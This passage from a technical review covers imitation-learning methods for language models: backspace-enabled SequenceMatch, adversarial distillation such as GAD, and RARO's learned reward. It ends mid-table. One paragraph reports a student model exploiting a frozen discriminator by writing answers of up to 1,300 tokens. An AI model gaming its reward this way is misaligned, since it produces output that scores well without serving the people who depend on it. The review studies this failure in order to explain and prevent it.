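In their toy chain of $n$ tokens with an error rate of $\epsilon$, the KL divergence is about $n\epsilon$, but the χ² divergence between model and data equals the square of $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, the probability that a generated text leaves the data. For 200 tokens and an error rate of 1%, that probability is 0.87 and its square 0.75. (Cundy and Ermon describe it as the probability of staying within the data, but the formula gives the probability of leaving.)

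As they write it, the χ² divergence is still an average over the data. A text that the data never contain affects it only by taking probability away from texts that they do contain. Cundy and Ermon therefore compare the data with an even mixture of the data and the model's own text. If $P$ is the data distribution and $Q$ the model's, twice this divergence is

$$\sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{P(x)+Q(x)}.$$

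For a text outside the data, $P(x)$ is zero and the term reduces to $Q(x)$, so each such text adds its full probability under the model to the total. In the chain, the erroneous texts contribute 0.87 and the shortfall in correct ones another 0.66. The best reward, $2(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, also lies between −2 and 2, whereas under plain χ² it has no lower limit.

Penalizing errors doesn't teach a model what to do after making one. Suppose every text in the data reads "The sky is blue" and the model has just written "The sky is plate". Whatever it adds, the text will still contain "plate", so every continuation is equally far from the data and the divergence can't favor one over another. In real prose, later words can often make sense of an odd one, but adding more digits can't correct a wrong digit in the answer to a sum.

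Deleting a wrong token reduces the share of the occupancy measure that falls on texts containing the error. Suppose the 50th token is wrong and the discount factor is 0.99. If the model never deletes the token, texts containing the error make up about 61% of the total occupancy, counting a finished text as staying in its last state forever. If the model deletes it immediately, they make up about 0.6%.

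### The backspace action

SequenceMatch changes the decision process by adding a backspace action to the vocabulary. Backspace deletes the last token of the current text and has no effect at the start marker. Cundy and Ermon chose it partly for efficiency, because appending a token and deleting from the end are the only edits that don't force the model to reprocess later tokens.

The delete action also changes the mathematics, because a model can now reach the same partial text through many sequences of actions and at several different steps. Matching the demonstrator's states therefore becomes a separate requirement, as it is for a robot.

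Finished human texts contain no deletions, so Cundy and Ermon insert some. At each position, with a small probability $\eta$, they add a random token followed by a backspace. "The sky is blue" might become "The sky is plate ⌫ blue", which the model processes as follows:

| Input token | Earlier inputs it can use | Action the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| The | none | sky |
| sky | The | is |
| is | The, sky | blue |
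| plate | The, sky, is | backspace |
| is (copy) | The, sky | blue |
| blue | The, sky, is (copy) | end of text |

After the first "is", the model still learns to write "blue". The wrong token, "plate", appears in the input but not as a target, so the model learns to delete it without learning to write it.

The backspace never appears as an input. Once the model has deleted "plate", the text is "The sky is" again, so the preprocessing supplies a second copy of "is" with the position number of the first. An attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens each position can use, hides "plate" and the original "is" from all later positions. The model can therefore process the whole sequence in one parallel pass, as in MLE training, though each inserted error adds two positions. During generation, a deletion only requires rolling back the cache of stored computations by one token.

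### How the model's own samples enter the loss

Apart from constants, which $\lambda$ can absorb, the loss is the offline IQ-Learn loss with one more term:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_E\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\, b(s,a)^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[b(s,a)^2\big],$$

where $b(s,a)$ is the logit of the chosen action minus $\gamma v(s')$, the discounted value of the next state. (Cundy and Ermon estimate part of the first average from the model's samples to reduce noise, which leaves the optimum unchanged.)

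The last term lets the model learn deletion from its own text. The likelihood term lowers the logits of tokens that the demonstrators didn't choose. When the model samples such a token, the squared penalty pushes the value of the resulting text toward that low logit. If the model then samples a backspace, the penalty pushes the backspace's logit toward the value of the text before the mistake, which is higher because demonstrations pass through it. For example, suppose that $\gamma = 1$, that the text before the mistake has a value of 3, and that continuing after the mistake leads to a text with a value of 1. The penalty is zero when the logits for backspacing and continuing are 3 and 1, which makes the backspace $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as continuing. A model that never samples a backspace can't learn deletion this way, so the inserted errors are needed to get it started.

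Training begins with only the next-token loss on the sequences with inserted errors. The weight of the SequenceMatch loss then rises to 80% over 2,000 steps. A buffer holds 1,000 texts the model generated earlier, and training uses each about eight times, so the model doesn't have to generate new text at every step.

### Arithmetic, translation and web text

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama2-7b, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They compressed its weights to 4 bits and trained only the output layer and adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen network. Their most useful control, which they call behavior cloning, uses the same inserted errors and backspace but trains with only the next-token loss.

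In the main arithmetic task, the model computes sums and differences in bases up to 10, with 5,000 training questions and 200 test questions. SequenceMatch reached 85–90% accuracy, beating both plain MLE and the control. Without inserted errors, its advantage was small. Inserting random tokens as errors helped SequenceMatch somewhat but did not help the control, while inserting random digits, which resemble real mistakes, helped both. The gain therefore seems to require both the new loss and some practice in deleting. When SequenceMatch used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, accuracy was only 60% and the gradients often spiked.

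The other tasks give weaker evidence. On multiplication, SequenceMatch scored 53% and 56% at two noise levels, compared with 49% for MLE and 50–51% for the control. On English-to-French translation, it scored 37 and 36 BLEU (each ±4), compared with 31 for MLE and 32–34 for the control. On prime factorization, every model scored 8% or less.

For open-ended text, the model continued 256-token prompts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for another 256 tokens. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written ones. Higher scores are better on every measure here except perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human text.

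| | MLE | MLE, contrastive sampling | MLE, unlikelihood loss | MLE with backspace | SequenceMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| N-gram entropy | 4.57 | 4.43 | 4.57 | 4.59 | 4.60 |
| Diversity | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | 6.99 | not given | 7.10 | 7.02 | 7.13 |

SequenceMatch has the best MAUVE score, but its lead over the unlikelihood loss, which penalizes repeated phrases, is within the 0.02 error on each score. That error comes from two draws of evaluation samples, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. SequenceMatch didn't improve diversity over MLE. The models sampled from their full distributions at temperature 1, whereas developers often exclude the least likely tokens. Excluding them removes many of the errors that a backspace would repair, so SequenceMatch could help less in ordinary use.

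Cundy and Ermon also inserted errors to test whether the model would delete them. When they put wrong digits in four arithmetic answers, the model began by deleting in all four cases. They count three correct final answers, but the completions they print contain only two. For 4354 + 33 in base 8, the model ended with 4417 instead of 4407. In news and web text, it immediately removed stray foreign characters. But it kept the random word "operations" after "A recount is not automatic," and continued with a quotation from an operations manager, which suggests it can miss mistakes that look plausible.

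Training with SequenceMatch is much slower than one would expect from its masking scheme alone. On texts of 1,024 tokens, an average training step took 5.4 times as long as with MLE, because the loss needs extra computation on the generated texts, the unusual masks rule out some fast GPU routines, and sampling takes additional time. On the short arithmetic answers, a step took less than twice as long.

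### Why training on one's own text needs a way back

Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small accuracy gains of their online method to append-only generation. Their method applies almost the same penalty as SequenceMatch to the model's own text, but has no backspace. They suggest that new actions for recovering from mistakes could make online training more effective. The arithmetic results fit this explanation, since SequenceMatch also gained little when it had no examples of deletion. The explanation still lacks a direct test, because neither group trained the same model on the same samples with and without the backspace action.

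Later work has kept the idea of deletion but mostly dropped the imitation objective. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) trains models of 100 and 300 million parameters to write with a movable cursor that can insert and delete. The models learn by ordinary next-action prediction on sequences with inserted errors, followed in some versions by reinforcement learning. They delete an immediately repeated token with probability 0.85–0.87 and a correct token with probability 0.01–0.04, but they rarely catch a plausible token substituted for the correct one. Adding deletion to the 100-million-parameter model did not clearly change how often two strong language models, used as judges, chose its text. In most comparisons, both judges chose the text of an ordinary model of the same size.

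Part of the difficulty is choosing which mistakes to train on. *Non-Monotonic Autoregressive Sequence Model* trains an erase token on the model's own errors, then uses reinforcement learning to reward deletions that help and penalize the others. *BackPlay* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes, and likewise treats the choice of training errors as the central design problem.

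### Correction in a chain of thought

Reasoning models can already recover from mistakes. They work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering, and they can write "wait" and try another approach. This suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, so a solution that includes a corrected mistake but reaches the right answer earns the full reward. Occupancy matching would treat the same solution as unlike the demonstrations, unless they also contained corrected mistakes.

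Appending a correction leaves the mistake in the context, where it can do further harm. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and replaced their earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were affected just as much. Accuracy was much higher with a fully correct history, which is what perfect deletion would produce. Models that think before answering did not show this effect, so on this task a chain of thought can substitute for deletion.

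Errors inside the chain of thought are harder to correct. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 484 failed attempts by four models to solve hard math problems. In 89% of them, an early wrong commitment shaped the rest of the solution, and later checking failed to revise it. This figure covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often models recover. They also restarted solutions from different points. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, restarting just before the wrong step gave a correct answer in 17.5% of attempts, compared with 6.7% when they kept that step and restarted from a later attempt at checking. The gap was smaller, but in the same direction, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

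This is the best evidence that removing an error can work better than leaving it in and continuing. But removal isn't always worthwhile, because something has to find the error first. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to predict where to cut. Their system raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for GPT-OSS-120B.

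Experiments with planted errors look more favorable to chain of thought. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in 55–78% of grade-school math problems while leaving the planted error uncorrected in their reasoning, and openly corrected it in under 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered by explicit backtracking in 43% of these problems and 82% of harder ones. Models that aren't built for reasoning can recover too. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), two such models with about 70 billion parameters roughly matched the reasoning model QwQ on a math benchmark. A model may recover more easily from a planted error than from one of its own, since it had no tendency to make the planted one.

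Noticing errors seems to be the larger obstacle for models. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found only five cases in which DeepSeek-R1 corrected a failed answer by checking its work afterward, and all five corrections were changes of format. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise finds that final accuracy depends mostly on the first answer a model reaches. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes failed self-correction in four smaller open models mainly to poor monitoring, though the models solved fewer than 40% of problems even with the error located. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on some step-by-step tasks, but less often on a logic benchmark.

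A model with a backspace still has to notice its mistakes, as the "operations" example shows. The backspace's remaining advantage over chain of thought is that it removes the error from the context. But a single token may be too small a unit to delete in reasoning, where the mistake is often an assumption several sentences long. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) therefore proposes checkpoints at which a model can erase or resample a whole segment of reasoning before later steps build on it.

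## Training against a discriminator

Inverse soft Q-learning and SequenceMatch compute the reward from the language model's own logits. Adversarial methods for text instead follow GAIL's loop. The policy generates texts, the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the demonstrations, and its scores become the reward for the next policy update. In the methods below, the discriminator scores whole texts rather than single tokens.

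### The best possible discriminator

For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{demo}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ among the demonstrations and $p_{\text{model}}(y)$ its probability under the policy. The discriminator outputs $D(y)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is a demonstration. If it trains on equal numbers of both kinds of answer, it maximizes

$$\sum_y \Big( p_{\text{demo}}(y) \log D(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y) \log\big(1 - D(y)\big) \Big).$$

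A sufficiently flexible discriminator can set $D(y)$ separately for each answer, so we can maximize each term by itself. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{demo}}/D = p_{\text{model}}/(1-D)$. This leads to the same formula as for GAIL, with the probabilities of whole answers in place of occupancies:

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)}.$$

The log odds of this estimate, $\ell = \log \frac{D^*}{1-D^*}$, equal $\log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}}{p_{\text{model}}}$. Suppose the demonstrations give answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the model does the reverse. Then $D^*$ is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the log odds are 1.39 and −1.39.

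*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to turn the log odds into a reward. GAIL uses $\log(1+e^{\ell})$, which is always positive. Another method uses $\ell$ itself, whose average over the policy's answers is minus the reverse KL divergence. In simple arcade games, mostly negative rewards did poorly, probably because they encouraged agents to end the game early. Such rewards can similarly lead a language model to cut its answers short. A developer can avoid this by giving each finished answer one reward and subtracting the average reward for that prompt, since adding a constant to every reward then has no effect.

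### Why the gradient stops at the tokens

An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient because an image is a grid of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. But a token is a choice from a fixed list. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN* that a slight change to a token usually doesn't correspond to any other token.

The obstacle is the sampling step. To choose a token, a program draws a random number and picks the token whose share of the probability contains it. A tiny change in the model's parameters shifts these shares slightly but almost always leaves the same token selected. The derivative of the sampled token is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction for improvement.

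The average reward does change smoothly with the parameters. If $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, held fixed during the step, then

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big],$$

because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. This is the policy gradient. A developer can estimate the right-hand side from sampled answers, and the discriminator only has to supply a number for each. The drawback is noise. An image generator learns which pixels to change, whereas the policy learns only that one whole answer scored better than another.

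### SeqGAN and TextGAIL

SeqGAN was an early application of this approach to text, with a small recurrent network as its policy. Its discriminator scored only finished sequences, so to estimate the value of a token in the middle of a text, Yu and colleagues had the policy complete the text several times from that point and averaged the discriminator's scores. They compare this to chess and Go, where players sometimes give up an immediate advantage to win later.

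In a synthetic test, a randomly initialized network generated the training data, so Yu and colleagues could calculate the probability of any generated sequence under that network. The average negative log-likelihood was 8.74 for SeqGAN and 9.04 for MLE, where lower is better. This measure ignores diversity, so a model that endlessly repeated the network's most probable sequence would get the best score. Yu and colleagues also asked 70 experts to judge whether Chinese poems were human-written. The experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42% of the MLE model's and 60% of the real ones.

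Later researchers tuned the sampling temperature and found that most text GANs (generative adversarial networks) did worse than maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) suspected that the discriminators were too weak, so they started from pretrained networks. They used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the policy and RoBERTa, with 125 million, as the discriminator. Their discriminator compares a generated answer with the human answer to the same prompt instead of judging it alone. They updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move it. They also mixed human answers, with a constant reward, into the policy's training batches, starting at 30% of the batch and reducing the share over time.

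Pretraining alone did not keep training stable. On the task of writing a sentence that contains given words, training diverged when Wu and colleagues used SeqGAN's method with pretrained networks, and also when they removed PPO from their own method. Without the human answers, perplexity rose from 15 to 133. With all the changes in place, human judges preferred TextGAIL to MLE by 60% to 35% on this task and by 61% to 23% on story endings. They had no significant preference on image captions or news text, which the models wrote without a prompt.

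The discriminator's reward seems to draw heavily on what RoBERTa learned in pretraining. When Wu and colleagues used the discriminator to pick the sensible ending of a story, it was right 79% of the time. The accuracy was 51% for a discriminator without pretraining, and 70% when they picked the ending that the MLE-trained GPT-2 gave a higher probability.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) introduces Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which applies the loop to chat models with billions of parameters. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, so the demonstrations come from a model instead of people. Companies that sell access to a model often provide its text but not its token probabilities. The standard method then is sequence-level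 knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which is SFT on the teacher's answers.

GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives a score $s(x,y)$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_T) - s(x, y_S)\big),$$

where $y_T$ is the teacher's answer, $y_S$ is the student's, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's answer leads by 2. The best possible score is again the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt.

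Chi and colleagues use this score as the student's reward and train the student with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student writes eight answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. A small penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

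With an ideal discriminator, this training would push the student toward a lower reverse KL divergence from the teacher, although GRPO's division changes the weight of each prompt. In a toy experiment consistent with this, Chi and colleagues trained a student that could represent only one peak to imitate a teacher distribution with several. Under GAD, the student concentrated on the teacher's peaks it could reach, whereas under SeqKD it spread its probability over all the outputs.

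The main experiments used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. The students were five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Training began with one warm-up epoch, in which the student learned the teacher's answers by SFT and the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial epochs followed. For the largest student, this took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

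GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated both the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's percentage of the combined ratings, so 50 means the two ratings are equal. The right half of the table gives averages over Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, three sets of instructions from outside the training data.

| Student | LMSYS, before training | LMSYS, SeqKD | LMSYS, GAD | Other sets, before training | Other sets, SeqKD | Other sets, GAD |
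|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on LMSYS and 49.8 on the other sets, so the 14B student was comparable to its teacher by this measure. GAD beat SeqKD for every student on every test set. On the unfamiliar sets, SeqKD barely helped the two smaller Qwen students and slightly hurt the largest, while GAD improved all three by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

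Chi and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning generalizing better than SFT. They also found that the SeqKD student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet received lower scores from GPT-4o.

### What a GPT-4o score can show

GPT-4o rated GAD's answers higher than SeqKD's on average, but these scores can't establish that a 14-billion-parameter model has GPT-5-Chat's knowledge or reasoning ability. The scale hardly separated the two models even before distillation, when the 14B student scored 50.0 on LMSYS, only 1.7 points below the teacher. If the reference answer gets an 8, the teacher's 51.7 corresponds to a rating of about 8.6, and a score of 52.1 to about 8.7. Many answers to ordinary chat prompts are good enough that a grader has little reason to mark them down.

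Answer length may also have affected the scores. GPT-4o was instructed to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, and level of detail", and longer answers usually contain more detail. On LMSYS, the 14B student trained with GAD wrote 439 tokens on average, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the SeqKD student. Chi and colleagues write that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution. This is roughly true for the Qwen students on Vicuna, but on LMSYS the 14B student's answers became 36% longer than before training. Some of the gain in GPT-4o's scores may therefore come from departing from the teacher's demonstrations by writing longer answers.

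Chi and colleagues also selected each model's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, which would inflate the results if the selection used the test prompts. Human judges compared GAD's answers with those of SeqKD and the untrained students, and GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons. The judges did not compare GAD with GPT-5-Chat, so the claim that GAD matches it depends on the automatic scores.

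In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta (2026) reran GAD and SeqKD with three other language models as judges. GAD scored higher on average for both of their students under every judge. Its lead for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, compared with about 1.7 in the earlier evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge. The Meta group's main run used only about half of the training prompts, which could explain some of the difference. The direction of the result therefore seems fairly robust, but the size of the lead depends on the judge.

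The discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student 89% of the time, averaged over a GAD run with Qwen2.5-7B. If the student fully matched its teacher, this would fall to 50%. GAD can thus produce answers that a judge rates about as highly as the teacher's, even though a discriminator still easily tells them apart.

### When the discriminator wins too early

A new student's answers often differ from the teacher's in obvious ways, such as style. If the discriminator learns to separate them perfectly, every answer the student is likely to write gets a very low score, and the student learns little about which of its answers are better. Using the probability $D$ as the reward, as in SeqGAN, can make this worse by shrinking the differences between low scores. For example, two answers with log odds of −8 and −6 get rewards of 0.0003 and 0.0025, which are almost the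 same, whereas using the log odds as the reward would keep the gap of 2.

The warm-up in GAD narrows the initial gap between student and teacher. When Chi and colleagues skipped only the student's warm-up, the 7B model's LMSYS score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. When they skipped only the discriminator's, it fell to 49.0, slightly below SeqKD. Replacing a 3B student's 3B discriminator with a 7B one lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. The 3B student scored 1.0 point higher with the Bradley–Terry loss than with the usual classification loss. This agrees with TextGAIL, where performance dropped when the discriminator no longer compared each answer with a human one.

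The Bradley–Terry loss has its own weakness, which Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. GRPO learns from differences among the student's answers, but this loss only trains the discriminator to rank the teacher's answer above them. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0. The average loss is 0.127. If the student answers instead score 1 and −1, it rises to 0.181. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers have the same score.

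This is consistent with the result that the best score is a log ratio, which generally differs between answers, because the ratio is informative only for answers that both models might write. When the teacher would write none of the student's answers, training does little to make the discriminator rank them.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Differences of 0.01 in a group with almost equal scores become as large as differences of 1 in a well-separated group, even if they are only noise. In a GAD run with a 3B student, Cui and colleagues compared the spread of scores within each group of eight answers to the overall spread at that step. The within-group spread was less than 15% of the overall spread in about 8.5% of groups, and this share hardly changed between the start and the end of training.

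To correct this, they add a penalty that pulls the eight scores for each prompt toward the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Before the policy update, they also raise the standardized scores to a power greater than 1 while keeping their signs, which gives large differences more weight. The share of low-spread groups fell to between 1.3% and 1.9%, and all the remaining groups consisted of eight identical answers. Cui and colleagues report consistent gains over GAD. But the penalty pushes scores apart even when the answers are equally good. It also provides no information about which answer is better, so the usefulness of the added spread depends on how well the discriminator already ranks the answers.

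### A reward that moves with the policy

The best discriminator depends on $p_{\text{model}}$, so each policy update changes the reward that the next update should use, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the reward function fixed throughout training. When Yu and colleagues trained SeqGAN with many policy updates for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but the outdated discriminator then became misleading. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator after each brief round of policy updates.

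Freezing the discriminator keeps the reward fixed, but the student can then learn to exploit it. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a warmed-up student's answers and then used it as a permanent reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD, which kept retraining the discriminator, ran for thousands of steps without this behavior. The discriminator therefore has to be retrained as the policy changes. PPO's limit on each update and GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the policy from changing too fast for the discriminator to adapt.

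Retraining on only the latest answers can also make the discriminator forget earlier mistakes. For example, a student might first hallucinate answers and then, after an update, refuse unhelpfully. The discriminator then trains only on the refusals and may stop penalizing hallucinations, so the student can return to them.

### Which student answers should train the discriminator

Ma and colleagues address forgetting by keeping earlier student answers, which they call persistent negatives, in the discriminator's training data. They keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool and the other half from the current student. The policy update still uses only fresh answers, so the student's training remains on-policy.

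Their analysis starts from the best possible Bradley–Terry score,

$$s^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $q$ is the distribution of student answers in the discriminator's training data and $c(x)$ is any constant for that prompt. Changing the mixture of old and new answers therefore changes the reward itself. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the current student does the reverse. With only fresh answers, A's score is 2.77 higher than B's. If recent students gave each answer half the time and the pool supplies half of the batch, the gap falls to 2.01. The reward still favors A but reacts less to the latest version of the student.

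In this example, the change would not affect GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. The pool matters when there are more than two kinds of answer, because it then changes some gaps more than others.

The pool also biases the reward. Suppose the student has reached the teacher's 80–20 split while the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. A's score is then 0.77 higher than B's, which pushes the student past the teacher. With only fresh answers, the gap would be zero. The bias disappears once the student stops changing and the pool fills with its current answers. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool gives a more accurate reward if it reduces the estimate's variance by more than it adds in squared bias, but they assume this condition holds and don't measure it.

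Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5-Chat's answers as demonstrations and the same amount of discriminator training as GAD. It beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. The combinations share prompts and reference answers, so the 24 results are not independent, and they used only three training seeds for each student.

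The discriminator's accuracy also became steadier. In one run of 748 steps, the standard deviation of its accuracy on fresh answers fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and it dropped below chance once instead of six times. Each discriminator faced a different student, so differences between the students could partly explain this. When Ma and colleagues gave the two final discriminators the same answers, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.80, so the pool changed the reward only moderately.

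The pool holds only about the last 16 steps of training. It can keep the reward from swinging with each update, but a habit the student dropped 100 steps earlier is no longer in it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for smoothing the reward than for long-term memory.

### A single snapshot instead of a loop

Another proposal avoids these problems by removing the discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the student's answers once, before any training. After a short warm-up with SFT, it applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. DPO raises the probability of the teacher's answer compared with the student's original answer, relative to a frozen copy of the warmed-up student. The student thus learns from its own typical mistakes without generating text during training.

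SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. Its training was 10 times as fast and used 27% less peak memory. If this result holds, much of GAD's advantage over SeqKD comes from contrasting the teacher's answers with the student's, and little from constantly retraining a discriminator. The comparison also used GPT-4o scores, so it has the same weaknesses as the original GAD results. Ma and colleagues did not include SODA in their tests.

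The method assumes that the student's original answers are almost always worse than the teacher's. That is plausible for a 3B model, but GPT-4o rated Qwen2.5-14B nearly as highly as GPT-5-Chat before any distillation. Chen and colleagues also expect the student's original answers to become less informative as training changes the student. An adversarial loop could therefore still have an advantage in longer training, when the student begins to make mistakes that were not in those answers.

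## Learning to reason from example answers alone

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, but most examples of good work, such as published poems and answers posted online, contain only the finished product. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches a model to answer without reasoning first. RLVR trains a model to reason, but it requires a program that can check the answer. Two adversarial methods, RARO and Reinforced Adversarial Learning, need only the example answers.

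### The sum over reasoning traces

Suppose that a policy receives a question $q$, writes a reasoning trace $z$ and then gives an answer $a$. The probability of a particular answer is

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid q)\, \pi(a \mid q, z).$$

The sum includes every possible trace, since any of them might precede the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ traces of 1,000 tokens. Maximum likelihood training would need the gradient of the logarithm of this sum, which no computer can calculate exactly.

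A developer can estimate the sum by sampling traces and averaging the probability each one gives the expert answer. But the estimate is poor if useful traces are rare. Suppose one trace in a thousand solves the problem and gives the expert answer a probability of 0.9, while the others give it almost none. A sample of 16 traces then has a 1.6% chance of including a useful one. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) proposes training a model to write traces when it already has the answer, then fine-tuning on those traces.

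Another approach rewards a trace for making the expert answer $a^*$ more probable. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several such rewards and recommend $\log \pi(a^* \mid q, z)$. This reward's average over traces is never higher than the true log likelihood. For example, if half of the traces give the expert answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.001, the average reward is −3.51 and the log likelihood is −0.80. On math problems with checkable answers, this reward did about as well as RLVR or better. On long answers that no program can check, where developers most need an alternative to RLVR, it only matched SFT, and the chain of thought shrank and stayed so short that the model had in effect stopped reasoning.

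### RARO: a learned reward in place of the sum

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduce Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). It trains a reward $r(a,q)$ that depends on the question and the answer but not on the trace. The policy maximizes this reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. As Cai and colleagues show, this objective equals

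$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(q), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}}{Z(q)},$$

where $Z(q)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this reward.

The next step is to adjust the reward until $\pi^*$ gives the expert answers a high likelihood. The log likelihood of an expert answer is $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q) + r(a,q)/\beta - \log Z(q)$. The first term still contains the sum over traces, but it doesn't depend on the reward's parameters $\phi$, so it disappears from the gradient. The gradient of $\log Z(q)$ is an average over the answers that $\pi^*$ gives. The result is

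$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r(a,q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

Each step raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers. A developer can estimate the average over the policy's answers by letting the model write traces and answers, then discarding the traces, without calculating the total probability of any answer. Since $\pi^*$ isn't available, RARO uses the current policy in its place and keeps training that policy with GRPO.

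The reward comes from a discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. In the simplest version, the critic labels a single answer "expert" or "policy" and gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". But once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the critic can only guess, and the policy's reward becomes noise.

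RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and allows it to call a tie:

| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
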